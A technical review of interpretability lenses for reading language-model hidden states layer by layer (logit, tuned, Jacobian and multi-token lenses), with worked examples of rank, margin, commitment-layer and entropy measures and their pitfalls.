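Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a word that the researchers know in advance and that appears in neither the prompt nor the expected output. The sets cover multi-step facts, associations, translation between languages, the order of operations in arithmetic, rhyming poetry and typing errors. The researchers read each lens at one chosen position and counted the word as recovered if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the fraction of words recovered. To get one score per lens, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the word first scores 1.

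| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts, associations | Slightly behind the Jacobian lens | Last; almost nothing on associations | Best |
| Translation, arithmetic, poetry, typing errors | Well behind the Jacobian lens | Last; almost nothing on poetry | Best |
| KL divergence from the model's output | In between through most of the network | Lowest at every depth | Highest through most of the network |

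The tuned lens failed almost completely where the next token was uninformative. The token after the position being read was a full stop in the association prompts and a line break in the poetry prompts, and a lens trained to predict the next token will rank punctuation highly there.

Individual prompts show the same difference. On the "Mars" prompt, the Jacobian lens reads out "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens already ranks "red" first from 38% of the model's depth. "Mars" sometimes appears in its readout, but lower, behind words that predict the output. An analyst who looked only at the tuned lens's top token could conclude that the model had computed the answer by that point, when it may only have had information from which a trained lens could predict it.

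Agreement between the lenses changes with depth:

- **Layers 0–33:** No two lenses agree, and the Jacobian lens is as noisy as the logit lens.
- **Layers 38–58:** The Jacobian lens begins to recover unspoken steps, which the logit lens mostly misses.
- **Layers 62–92:** The logit lens finds many of the same words as the Jacobian lens, while the tuned lens still shows the expected output.
- **Last few layers:** All three converge on the next token.

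The Jacobian lens therefore improves on the logit lens mainly in the middle of the network. *J-Space*, the Hugging Face article on the spider prompt, reports a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B. There, the Jacobian lens shows "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranks the concept first at layers 22–24, several layers before the word appears in the logit lens.

The scoring has two weaknesses. Accepting a hit at any layer favours a lens whose top words change from layer to layer, because more distinct words get a chance to match. Pass@k measures only how often a lens's top words include one the analyst already knows to look for, so a lens could score well even if its other top words are irrelevant. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot make sense of the top tokens at some positions, and have not measured how often this happens.

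### Why training skips the steps

Nanda suggests that a trained lens jumps to the answer because training finds whatever usually accompanies a concept by the last layer, including things that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of an extremely small increase in the concept, too small to trigger that later computation.

For example, let s be the strength of "spider" in a hidden state, and suppose that a later layer adds "eight" only when s is above 0.5. In the text used for fitting, s is always 0 or 1. A straight line fitted to these cases has a slope of 1, so it predicts "eight" whenever "spider" is present. The Jacobian lens uses the derivative, which is zero at both 0 and 1 because a tiny change in s doesn't cross the threshold, so it shows only "spider".

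This depends on how s is distributed. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) describes the Jacobian as the best linear approximation near a point and least squares as the best one over all the data. When the inputs are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the least-squares fit. If s were normally distributed in the example, and the threshold were a steep slope rather than a sudden jump, some values of s would fall on that slope. The average derivative would then equal the slope of the fitted line, and the Jacobian lens would also jump to "eight". The Jacobian lens's advantage therefore depends on real hidden states being far enough from normal and the later layers being nonlinear enough. The tuned lens minimises KL divergence rather than squared error, so the comparison is only approximate.

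Averaging also favours some concepts over others. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that, in several open models, the lens more readily picks out directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A concept the model uses differently in every context would tend to cancel out in the average, so the lens could miss it.

### Replications on other models

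Outside results are mixed. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. The review reports that the results on translation and typing errors replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not. Nanda thinks a mistake in the experiment or a weaker model could plausibly explain the failures. Scores on associations looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because the test accepted only one correct word and related words ranked much higher than others. Nanda still concludes that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, but expects many false positives and recommends using it to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

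*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a LessWrong post, is the clearest negative result. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. With 150, the correct answer still ranked 11,184th at the first layer tested and 405th at the ninth. Gurnee and colleagues would predict part of this, since the Jacobian lens was also the worst at predicting Claude's output. But the lens also lost on a second task where, according to its theory, it should win. Too few sequences seems an unlikely explanation, since 10 sequences worked well on Claude. Either the method works less well on small models or something else in the fit went wrong.

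*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared the Jacobian lens and the logit lens on Minerva-7B, an open model trained largely on Italian, by counting the prompts on which each lens found a word that the model suppressed in its output. At 61–94% of the network's depth, the Jacobian lens found such a word on 25 prompts, including all 21 on which the logit lens did. In the first 35% of the network, the Jacobian lens alone succeeded on six prompts and the logit lens alone on four, a difference the paper treats as noise. The numbers are small even in the later layers, where the lenses differed on only four prompts. If each lens were equally likely to succeed where the other failed, all four would favour the same lens one time in eight.

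The usefulness of a readout can also depend on which words the analyst looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used the Jacobian lens to predict, just before a response began, whether a model would emit a particular marker. With a word list from Gurnee and colleagues, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A longer list raised it to 0.717, though one benchmark remained near chance. The lens was the same both times, so a poor result from a word list is weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the information.

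The recipe can also fail on unusual architectures such as looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that a lens aimed at the state after the final pass gave no usable readouts on either of the two models tested. Fitting several lenses aimed at closer states solved the problem.

Several projects try to reduce the noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* keeps the averaging but changes how the backward pass handles some of the model's nonlinear parts, so errors build up less. It reports clearer early readouts and some concepts that the Jacobian lens misses. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides both lenses for eight models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* uses a third lens, the J++-lens, to look for backdoors in retrained models. This lens combines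 a similar backward pass with separate averages for eight groups of hidden states, and weights the averages by how well they reveal known unspoken steps on labelled tasks. In the backdoor tests, the plain Jacobian lens often raised the same unrelated words at many layers, while the J++-lens improved the method based on weight differences in all 12 settings. Because the J++-lens is fitted using labelled unspoken steps, a good score on similar prompts is weaker evidence for it than for a lens fitted only to ordinary text.

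Anyone who downloads a ready-made lens should check which version of the model it was fitted to. Neuronpedia's lens for one Gemma model, for example, came from the base version. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied the instruction-tuned version, so it fitted a new lens from 100 sequences for its main results and kept the downloaded one as a second measure. The Vicuna result suggests that a tuned lens borrowed from another version of the model often works, but it did not involve a Jacobian lens.

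### Do early layers guess common words?

The choice of lens affects a well-known claim about early layers. Gupta and colleagues found that their tuned lens ranked common words first in these layers. They interpret those words as the model's statistical guesses, reasoning that a common word is the best guess when there is little context.

Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, traced the tuned lens's advantage in Claude's early layers to its constant term, b. In the first third of the network, the lens's matrix is close to the identity, and removing b made its readouts almost the same as the logit lens's. The constant is the same for every input, but the hidden state still enters the readout, so their conclusion that the lens ignores the input is not strictly correct.

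A fitted lens can produce common words even if the model isn't promoting them. Suppose an early hidden state contained nothing that a lens could use to predict the next token. Training would then push the lens to give each token a probability equal to its average frequency. "The" makes up 4–5% of the text Gupta and colleagues used, so a count of top tokens would show "the" on every prompt, even though its probability would be only about 0.05.

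In their appendix, Gupta and colleagues test whether the lens causes the preference for common words. They first average the probability that the tuned lens gives each token at a layer and compare it with the average at the model's output. The two match, so the lens does not give common words too much probability overall. But a lens that output average token frequencies on every prompt would also pass this test, so passing does not show that the preference comes from the hidden state.

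In their second, more informative test, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so its own weight in the loss can't be the whole explanation. However, the other common words kept their full weight. If the unembedding matrix represents common words in similar directions, a constant that raises "a" and "of" will also raise "the".

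A training artefact can appear at some layers and not others, even if each layer's lens has the same training objective. A lens needs average frequencies only where the hidden state contains nothing more useful for prediction, and later states do contain more useful information. The shared objective therefore does not support Gupta and colleagues' further argument that an artefact should appear at every layer. Their experiments that move hidden states between prompts support the tuned lens around the middle of the network, where the model's predictions narrow to the permitted answers, but they do not test the guesses at layer 1.

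The appendix leaves the main question open because it never removes the constant. Running the lens on the same models without b, or giving it hidden states from unrelated prompts, would test the claim directly. The readouts vary at least somewhat, since about 10% of the early top tokens come from outside the 1,000 most common, while a fixed distribution would give the same top token every time. Gurnee and colleagues' result also comes from a different model and may not hold for Pythia. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a trained lens can extract little more than common words from the first layers. It does not prove that the model itself predicts those words, and the logit lens, which has no trained constant, shows mostly rare tokens at the same layers.

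### Concepts longer than one token

All of these lenses rank single tokens. When a Claude model's unspoken step was "photosynthesis", the best the Jacobian lens could show was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried a template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write passages that stop just before w would naturally appear. They averaged the hidden states at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, subtracted the average for all words, and corrected for the way the entries vary together:

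t_w = (Σ + λI)^(−1) (μ_w − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. The better a hidden state lines up with t_w, the higher w ranks. On 126 multi-step prompts, the template lens did about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as words grew longer. But the template lens sometimes jumps to the answer, as a tuned lens does, and a few irrelevant words appear near the top of its rankings on many texts. The template lens also needs a few hundred forward passes per word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

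The oracle lens, from the same researchers, drops the fixed list and instead trains two more models to describe a hidden state in short phrases. On faulty code, it produced "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug more precisely than a list of separate tokens could. The phrases accounted for 31% of the rescaled variation in hidden states, so they left most of the state undescribed.

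Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid most of this training. Their Concept Lens takes high-ranking tokens from an ordinary lens as possible first tokens and has the model complete them with the original prompt as context, as when "black" leads to "black hole" in their example. The method then puts each candidate into a fixed sentence, reads the model's hidden states there, and scores how well they match the state being interpreted.

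The method was tested on 2,400 prompts in each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It ranked the correct concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time when starting from the Jacobian lens and 54.5% when starting from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. Most failures occurred because the correct concept was never among the candidates. When it was added by hand, it reached the top ten in 80.2–98.8% of cases. The prompt is part of the model's input when it generates candidates, so a plausible phrase is not evidence by itself. The evidence is how well the phrase matches the hidden state, which the method scores separately.

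### Which lens to use

| Question | Lens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer does a hidden state best predict? | Tuned lens | It matches the final output best at every depth, but it may anticipate work that later layers have yet to do. |
| How close is a state to producing the answer directly? | Logit lens | It makes no allowance for what later layers will do. |
| Which words appear in the later layers, with no time for fitting? | Logit lens | It needs no training and finds much of what the Jacobian lens finds there. |
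| What unspoken step does the model work out in the middle layers? | Jacobian lens | It recovered these steps best on Claude, though results on smaller models are mixed. |
| What if that step takes several tokens? | Concept Lens, or a template lens for a known list of words | Single-token lenses show only fragments. |
| What does the model represent in its first third? | No established choice; try the R-lens | The logit and Jacobian lenses are noisy there, and a tuned lens may show mainly its own constant. |

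## Following one answer through the layers: rank, probability and margin

To follow one answer from layer to layer, an analyst reduces each readout to a single score for that answer. The usual heatmap is not enough because it leaves out an answer in second place. Lincroft and colleagues describe each cell as showing only the top token and one number, such as its probability or rank.

### One readout, six scores

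Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. At some layer, the lens gives "the" a logit of 5, "Paris" 4 and "Lyon" 3. Every other token has a lower logit, but there are so many of them that together they hold 78% of the probability.

| Score | Value for "Paris" | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Top token | Not first ("the" is) | Everything below first place |
| Rank in the vocabulary | 2 | The distance to the tokens above and below |
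| Probability in the vocabulary | 0.055 | Whether a rival answer or unrelated words hold the rest |
| Probability among "Paris" and "Lyon" only | 0.73 | That a third word is ahead of both |
| Margin over "Lyon" | +1 | The same |
| Margin over the strongest rival, "the" | −1 | That this rival is not an answer to the question |

A token's rank can show changes that don't appear in the top token or the probability. A token that climbs from 20,000th place to 50th is much closer to being the top prediction, though its probability may still round to zero. The forbidden word in *Semantic Gravity Wells* may have climbed in this way before its probability rose, but the paper plots only the probability. When ranks are combined across prompts, the median is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. A token that ranks first on 99 prompts and 50,000th on one has a median rank of 1 but a mean rank of about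 501.

Many papers simplify rank to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the answer is among the top 100 tokens, and the choice of cut-off can determine the result. *Silent Dissent* searched hidden states for a place or institution that a question implies but never names. In Qwen3.6-27B, the Jacobian lens put the right name in the top 100 more often than a control name, by 22 percentage points, while the logit lens showed no difference. Without the cut-off, the logit lens ranked the right name above the control about as well as the Jacobian lens did. The paper originally planned to use a cut-off of 10, but no layer passed the selection test with it on the first model's development data.

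Probabilities computed only among the allowed options add up to 1 at every layer, including layers where the lens produces noise and all the options rank in the thousands. They will therefore show a preference at each layer, real or not. A simple safeguard is to plot the options' total probability in the full vocabulary alongside them. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) did this in *Overthinking the Truth* for classification prompts whose worked examples had right or wrong labels. The wrong labels began to affect accuracy as the total probability of the label options rose.

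The margin over a named rival is the difference between two logits, m = z_a − z_b. Both probabilities have the same softmax total as their divisor, so it cancels, and the margin does not change when unrelated words gain or lose. It also gives the two-way probability directly:

p(a, among a and b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) applies this margin to hospital discharge summaries, subtracting the logit of "No" from that of "Yes" at every layer to see which diagnosis the model favours. A given margin means the same odds in any model, but a margin that is ordinary in one model may be exceptional in another. Sakib and colleagues add a correction to the two logits, using four times the strength for Qwen3 8B as for Llama 3.1 8B because Qwen's logits are larger.

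With more than two options, the margin over the strongest rival is positive exactly when the answer ranks first. The strongest rival can differ from layer to layer, so a drop in this margin may mean that a new rival's score has risen while the answer's score stayed the same.

### Spelling variants and answers of several tokens

One answer usually corresponds to several tokens, such as "Paris" with and without a leading space, or "Yes", "yes" and "YES". An analyst can follow only the variant that the model would actually output, take the best rank among the variants, or add up their probabilities. In terms of logits, adding probabilities means taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, for the answer's set of tokens A and the rival's set B:

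m = log Σ_(v in A) e^(z_v) − log Σ_(v in B) e^(z_v)

Sakib and colleagues use this to compare "current" and "past" drug use with "none" and "not applicable".

Suppose the two forms of "Paris" have logits of 2.0 and 1.5, and "London" with a leading space has 2.2. "London" then has the highest single logit. Combining the two forms of "Paris", by summing their exponentials and taking the natural log, gives 2.47, which puts "Paris" ahead by 0.27. But if the analyst also counts "London" without the space, at a logit of 1.0, the lead shrinks to 0.01. Counting more variants of an answer raises its score, so the analyst should count the same kinds of variant for every answer.

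In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tracked only the capital letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge that a middle layer might favour "b" or "second" instead, which their scores would miss.

For an answer of several tokens, the simplest method is to score the first one. This fails when two answers start with the same token, as "New York" and "New Delhi" do. It also misleads when the first token is common outside the answer. Gong and colleagues, whose Concept Lens completes such fragments, treat a high-ranking first token only as a clue. *Silent Dissent* looks up the first token of each main word in a name, excluding words like "University" and tokens that two of the compared names share, and keeps the best rank. A name with more words therefore has more chances to rank highly. Subtracting the control name's score offsets this only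 if the control has about as many words.

The alternative is to score the whole answer. Ranade (2026), in *TRACE*, does this as the first step of a method for correcting false answers. The model reads the question followed by a candidate answer, and the logit lens reads each position from which the model would predict one of the candidate's tokens. For a candidate with m tokens v_1 to v_m, the score at layer ℓ is the average log-probability:

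s_ℓ = (1/m) Σ_t log p_ℓ(v_t)

Scoring the candidates takes one run of the model for each. A softmax over the scores gives each candidate a share of the probability, and the margin is the difference between the two highest scores. Ranade leaves out the readout of the initial token vectors because it can reproduce the input.

Dividing by m keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they have more factors below 1, but it favors answers whose later tokens are easy to predict from the first. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.2, and a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The sums of their natural logarithms are −1.61 and −1.82, so the short answer scores higher. The averages are −1.61 and −0.61, so the long answer scores clearly higher, even though the model is no more likely to start it.

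The later tokens also have the start of the candidate as context. A good score for "York" at layer 10 shows that the lens can continue "New" with "York" at that depth, which is much easier than choosing New York as the answer. Plotting the first token separately is therefore useful even when the whole-answer score is the main measure.

### Correcting for a standing preference

A model can favour one option regardless of the question. Halawi and colleagues give the example of a task in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. The model tends to give "True" a higher probability than "False" whether or not they do. If "True" leads at layer 12 on such a task, the lead may not depend on the sentences.

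With two labels, their correction counts a prediction as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset, rather than above the other label's probability. Suppose "True" has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on two matching pairs and 0.7 and 0.6 on two non-matching ones. Choosing the more probable label gives "True" all four times, which is right twice. Choosing "True" only when its probability is above its median of 0.75 gives the right answer all four times. With k labels the threshold is the (k−1)/k quantile, so with four labels the correct label's probability has to be in the top quarter of its values over the dataset. Without the correction, accuracies at early layers were much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline.

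This method assumes that all labels are equally common, and it needs a whole dataset, so it cannot correct a single prompt. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal describe an older method that estimates the preference from an input without content, such as "N/A". With either method, the analyst should estimate the preference separately at each layer, since it can change with depth.

Shifting the margin by the same amount on every document helps only if the errors come from a constant preference for one answer. When Sakib and colleagues tried this, they corrected fewer wrong answers than they made wrong, at every strength and in both directions.

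### Commitment layer and changes of leader

Two numbers summarise how the leader changes over the layers. The commitment layer is the first layer from which the leader stays the same through the last layer. The number of changes is how many layers have a different leader from the layer before. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) define both in *When Does Depth Help?* for TabPFN-3, a transformer that classifies table rows instead of continuing text. In 72% of their cases, the predicted class reached its final value early in the 24 layers and stayed there. In another 16%, the prediction moved away from the final class and later returned to it.

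Suppose an eight-layer model has the following margins for an answer over its only rival:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Leader | rival | answer | rival | answer | answer | answer | answer | answer |
| Two-way probability | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The leading answer changes at layers 2, 3 and 4, so the commitment layer is 4. The two-way probability is only 0.60 at that layer, because commitment depends on which answer leads, not on how far ahead it is. The final probability is about 0.95. The margin dips from 2.6 to 2.2 at layer 7, but the same answer still leads. All three changes involve margins of 0.4 or less, so an analyst who ignored leads below 0.5 as noise would find no changes and put commitment at layer 5.

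Papers use several other definitions, which give different layers for these same margins:

| Definition | Layer |
|---|---|
| The answer leads for the first time | 2 |
| The leader no longer changes (commitment layer) | 4 |
| The two-way probability rises most in one step | 5 |
| The margin first exceeds 2.5 | 6 |
| The margin exceeds 2.5 and stays there | 8 |

In real models, a first crossing does not always lead to commitment. *Darkness Visible* (2026) records the layer of a 12-layer model at which the correct next token first ranks top under the tuned lens, and calls this event the first lock-in. It happens for 47% of the 204,800 tokens tested, but the model's final prediction is right for only 39%. In the difference, 8% of all tokens, the correct token ranked top at an earlier layer and then lost that rank, so about one lock-in in six did not last. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement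 and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (2025) avoids this confusion by separating the layer where the top token first matches the correct answer from the layer where it becomes final.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, apply a threshold to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the entire readout and the final output. This measure is a relative of KL divergence that is symmetric and has an upper limit. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less. They describe the rule as strict, but it also finds a first crossing, because their formula keeps the lowest value so far and ignores any later rise. The threshold does not carry over to other scores. Applied to the two-way probabilities above, it would put settling at layer 1, where the divergence is already about 0.25 bits but the rival still leads.

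Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal look for the layer at which the eventual winner's rank among the options improves most, averaged over a dataset. They call this the hard decision layer, and in each of four models they found it at nearly the same depth on all four question sets. In Qwen3-4B, on one set of science questions, the winner's average rank improved from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25, so the eventual winner already ranked first on almost every question. In Llama-3.1-8B, on harder questions, the average improved only from 2.72 to 1.97, so another option still ranked first on many questions at the supposed decision layer. They also used only the logit lens, which may have missed an earlier preference among the options.

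Sakib and colleagues instead locate commitment by the first large drop in the entropy of the two-way probabilities. They search from layer 10 onwards, then move the estimate back by at most two layers, but never below layer 10. The median result in Qwen3 8B was layer 10, so the rule returned its lowest allowed value for at least half the documents.

The commitment layer depends on which option leads at the last layer, so nobody can know at layer 4 whether the leader will stay the same. Every trajectory has a commitment layer, even a meaningless trajectory, because the last layer qualifies when no earlier one does. If the leader at each layer were chosen at random from two options, the commitment layer would on average be one layer before the last.

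*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) measures commitment by requesting a direct answer at several points in a written chain of reasoning. Commitment is the first point from which every later answer is correct, and a chain without such a point counts as uncommitted. Models could often answer correctly at the start but then lost that ability for a while, so stable commitment came late. The same method can be applied across layers to find when the correct answer, rather than whichever answer wins, takes a lasting lead.

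### Comparing models of different depth

The hard decision layer was 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (56% of depth), 20 of 32 in Mistral-7B (63%), 25 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (69%) and 32 of 40 in Granite-3.3-2B (80%). It came proportionally earlier in the larger models, but four models from four companies are too few to separate the effect of size from their other differences.

Researchers usually compare layers across models by their fraction of total depth. Chen and colleagues count a token as settling late if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers, which means from layer 31 in a 36-layer model. These fractions are only a rough guide because most of the extra layers in deeper models fall in the middle stretch that Lombardo and colleagues describe. Papers also differ in whether they number the first layer 0 or 1, and in whether they count the initial token vectors as a layer.

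The number of changes also depends on depth, because a deeper model has more steps at which the leader can change. If two options took the lead at random, the expected number would be 16 in a 33-layer model and 20 in a 41-layer one. Dividing by the number of steps gives a rate that is easier to compare across models. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) counted switches between "yes" and "no" when three vision-language models answered questions about objects in photographs. The answer switched more often when the image was noisier and when the object was less prominent. The researchers pooled raw counts from models of different depths, which does not distort these comparisons if every condition covers the same three models.

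### When four open models settle on an answer

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to apply these measures to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. Their paper, revised in March 2026, covers the early guesses discussed in the section on fitted lenses and includes three case studies of how many layers different answers need.

In the first, the models chose from fixed options in four tasks: multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), film-review sentiment, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two sentences are paraphrases. Each prompt included four worked examples. The average rank of the options improved greatly in the first half of the network, until they filled most of the top places. The second half determined their order. On MMLU, Pythia's leading option kept changing, and the middle layers leaned towards A. On sentiment, "positive" led on average until the last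 layer, so a readout of "positive" at layer 20 would have been weak evidence about any particular review.

They tested the two phases by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another. The steps were:

1. Run the model on a sentiment prompt and store the hidden state at one layer, at the position where the answer comes next.
2. Run it on an MMLU prompt and overwrite the state at the same layer and the corresponding position with the stored one.
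3. Let the remaining layers run and see whether the output is a letter from A to D or a sentiment label.

When the patch was in the early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters, but when it was beyond a transition around the middle, the model answered "positive" or "negative" to an exam question. This result does not involve a lens. Gupta and colleagues then used the tuned lens to predict where the transition occurs, taking the first layer at which the options fill all the top places (four for MMLU, two for sentiment). The prediction matched the patching result in three of the models but came too late in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" ranked among the top sentiment labels though it was not an option, and a lower-case letter sometimes took one of the top places on MMLU. The error came partly from how they had defined the set of allowed tokens.

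The patch is good evidence that the type of answer becomes fixed around the middle layers. It is weaker evidence about the first phase than it may seem, because after an early patch the later layers can still collect the letters from the rest of the MMLU prompt. It also doesn't test whether the later layers choose between the options. Patching between two MMLU questions with different answers would test this by showing the layer at which the first question's letter starts to appear as the answer to the second.

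Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report a more abrupt decision, but this is not necessarily a contradiction. They used the logit lens on newer models, all trained to follow instructions. The tuned lens can pick up weak early signs of an answer, which would make the same decision look more gradual.

The second case study used questions from MQuAKE, a collection of facts, and recorded the first layer at which each token of a correct answer reached a given rank. One-token answers reached first place at about layer 15 in Pythia and 20 in Llama3-8B. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both models, but the tokens after it needed far fewer layers. For three-token answers in Pythia, the averages were layers 27, 20 and 12. Once the model has written "New York", for example, "City" is easy to predict. Results were similar when the study recorded the last layer at which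 a token crossed the rank threshold instead of the first.

The three averages come from different sets of facts, so part of the difference between them could reflect which facts are in each set. For Pythia, 409 prompts contributed a first token and 924 a third. For GPT2-XL, the numbers were 98 and 631. Gupta and colleagues also repeated the analysis on wrong answers, using another language model to mark where each answer ended. Later tokens still mostly appeared at earlier layers, but longer answers did not need more layers than one-token answers, a difference that has so far appeared only when the model is right.

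The third case study grouped predicted tokens by part of speech, with 100,000 prompts per group. In Pythia and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top-ranked token at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top token was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction if that prediction was a function word or punctuation.

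The dispute over early layers affects this last result most. If the tuned lens ranks "the" first whenever it lacks more specific information, every prompt that ends in "the" will appear to settle at once, whether measured by the first crossing or the last. Chen and colleagues provide better support. They used the unembedding matrix without any trained correction, so a trained constant cannot explain their result. The evidence is a single answer by GPT-OSS-120B, which they plot in full. In it, words like "and" and "is" often settle in fairly shallow layers, while the tokens after "+" and "=" and the answer itself settle much deeper.

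## Measuring entropy at every layer

Layer-wise entropy measures the spread of each readout as a single number. Unlike a rank or a margin, it doesn't require the analyst to choose an answer to follow, so it works on any prompt, including one with no known answer.

### Formula, units and ceiling

If a lens gives token v the probability p_ℓ(v) at layer ℓ, the entropy at that layer is

H_ℓ = −Σ_v p_ℓ(v) log p_ℓ(v)

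Entropy is in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms and in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and 1 nat equals 1.44 bits. GPT-2's maximum entropy, the logarithm of its vocabulary size, is 15.6 bits or 10.8 nats. A value of 10 on a plot without units could therefore be close to the maximum, if it is in nats, or well below it, if it is in bits. Raising 2 to the entropy in bits gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, so 10 bits corresponds to a choice among 1,024 equally likely tokens.

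In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to measure entropy in three Llama-2 models. The models' vocabulary of 32,000 tokens limits entropy to about 15 bits. Some prompts asked for a Chinese translation of a French word, such as "fleur". In the first half of the layers, entropy was around 14 bits, equivalent to about 16,000 equally likely tokens. It then dropped sharply as the English word ("flower") gained probability, and stayed low, rising slightly when the Chinese word became more likely than the English one.

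The calculation takes three lines:

```
logits = to_float32(W_U @ final_norm(h))
logp   = log_softmax(logits)
H_bits = -sum(exp(logp) * logp) / ln(2)
```

Working with log-probabilities avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A common shortcut is to compute the probabilities first and add a tiny constant, such as 10^−15, inside the logarithm. In the 16-bit format float16, that constant rounds to zero, so a single token with zero probability makes the entropy sum undefined.

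### Entropy over a few options

An analyst who cares only about certain answers can rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute the entropy of those, as Sakib and colleagues do for "Yes" and "No". With two options, the entropy depends only on the size of the margin between their logits. It is 1 bit at a margin of 0, 0.84 bits at ±1 and 0.28 bits at ±3. The entropy therefore adds nothing to a plot of the margin, and it doesn't show which answer is more likely.

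*LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a method for spotting memorised test questions, restricts the readout to the ten digits. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens that stand for the same digit, rescales the ten totals to sum to 1 and computes their entropy, which is at most 3.3 bits. If it counts only single-digit tokens, it misses part of what some models would write. For example, Llama 3.1, one of the models tested, has a single token for a number like "204".

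As with two-way probabilities, rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to one can show a preference even where the options have almost no probability. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) measured the confidence of models that label news as real or fake by answering A or B. It compared confidence based on the top token in the full vocabulary with confidence based on A and B alone. Which measure was used made little difference to the main results, but in the middle layers the top token was often an ordinary word, so entropy calculated over only A and B may mean little there.

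### Averaging over positions

Every position in a text has its own entropy at each layer. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, keeps these values separate, giving a sequence of entropies for each layer. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training reasoning models, averages each layer's entropy over all the tokens the model generates.

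Averaging entropy across token positions reduces noise, but it can hide the position that matters. Suppose a ten-token response has nine predictable tokens at 0.1 bits each and one, where the model has to choose the answer, at 6 bits. The average is 0.69 bits, the same as for a response with 0.69 bits at every position. The result also depends on whether the average is taken before or after computing entropy. If the readouts at two positions each give probability 1 to a different token, the average of their entropies is zero, but the entropy of their average is 1 bit.

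Mixing different kinds of position can also mislead. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) studied a 12-layer GPT-2 fine-tuned to reason either in words or by a method called Coconut, which feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input. At the positions of written reasoning, entropy started high and fell by layers 8–9. At the Coconut positions, it was low in every layer, possibly because the input there is already a last-layer state, which the unembedding matrix can decode before any layer has run. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a two-layer model trained from scratch, entropy was higher at the Coconut positions than at the written-reasoning positions.

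### When entropy and margin disagree

Two readouts can have the same leading probability and differ greatly in entropy and margin:

| | Two-way tie | Leader with a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Leading token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Other tokens | One at 0.5 | 1,000 at 0.0005 each |
| Entropy | 1 bit | 6.0 bits |
| Margin over the strongest rival | 0 | 6.9 |
| Entropy of the top two tokens only | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

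The tie is much more certain than the leader with the long tail when measured by entropy. It is as uncertain as possible when measured by margin, whereas the leader is 1,000 times as probable as any rival. The entropy of the top two tokens agrees with the margin. Entropy over the full vocabulary is better for judging whether the model has narrowed down its options at all, while the margin is better for judging whether a small push could change the answer.

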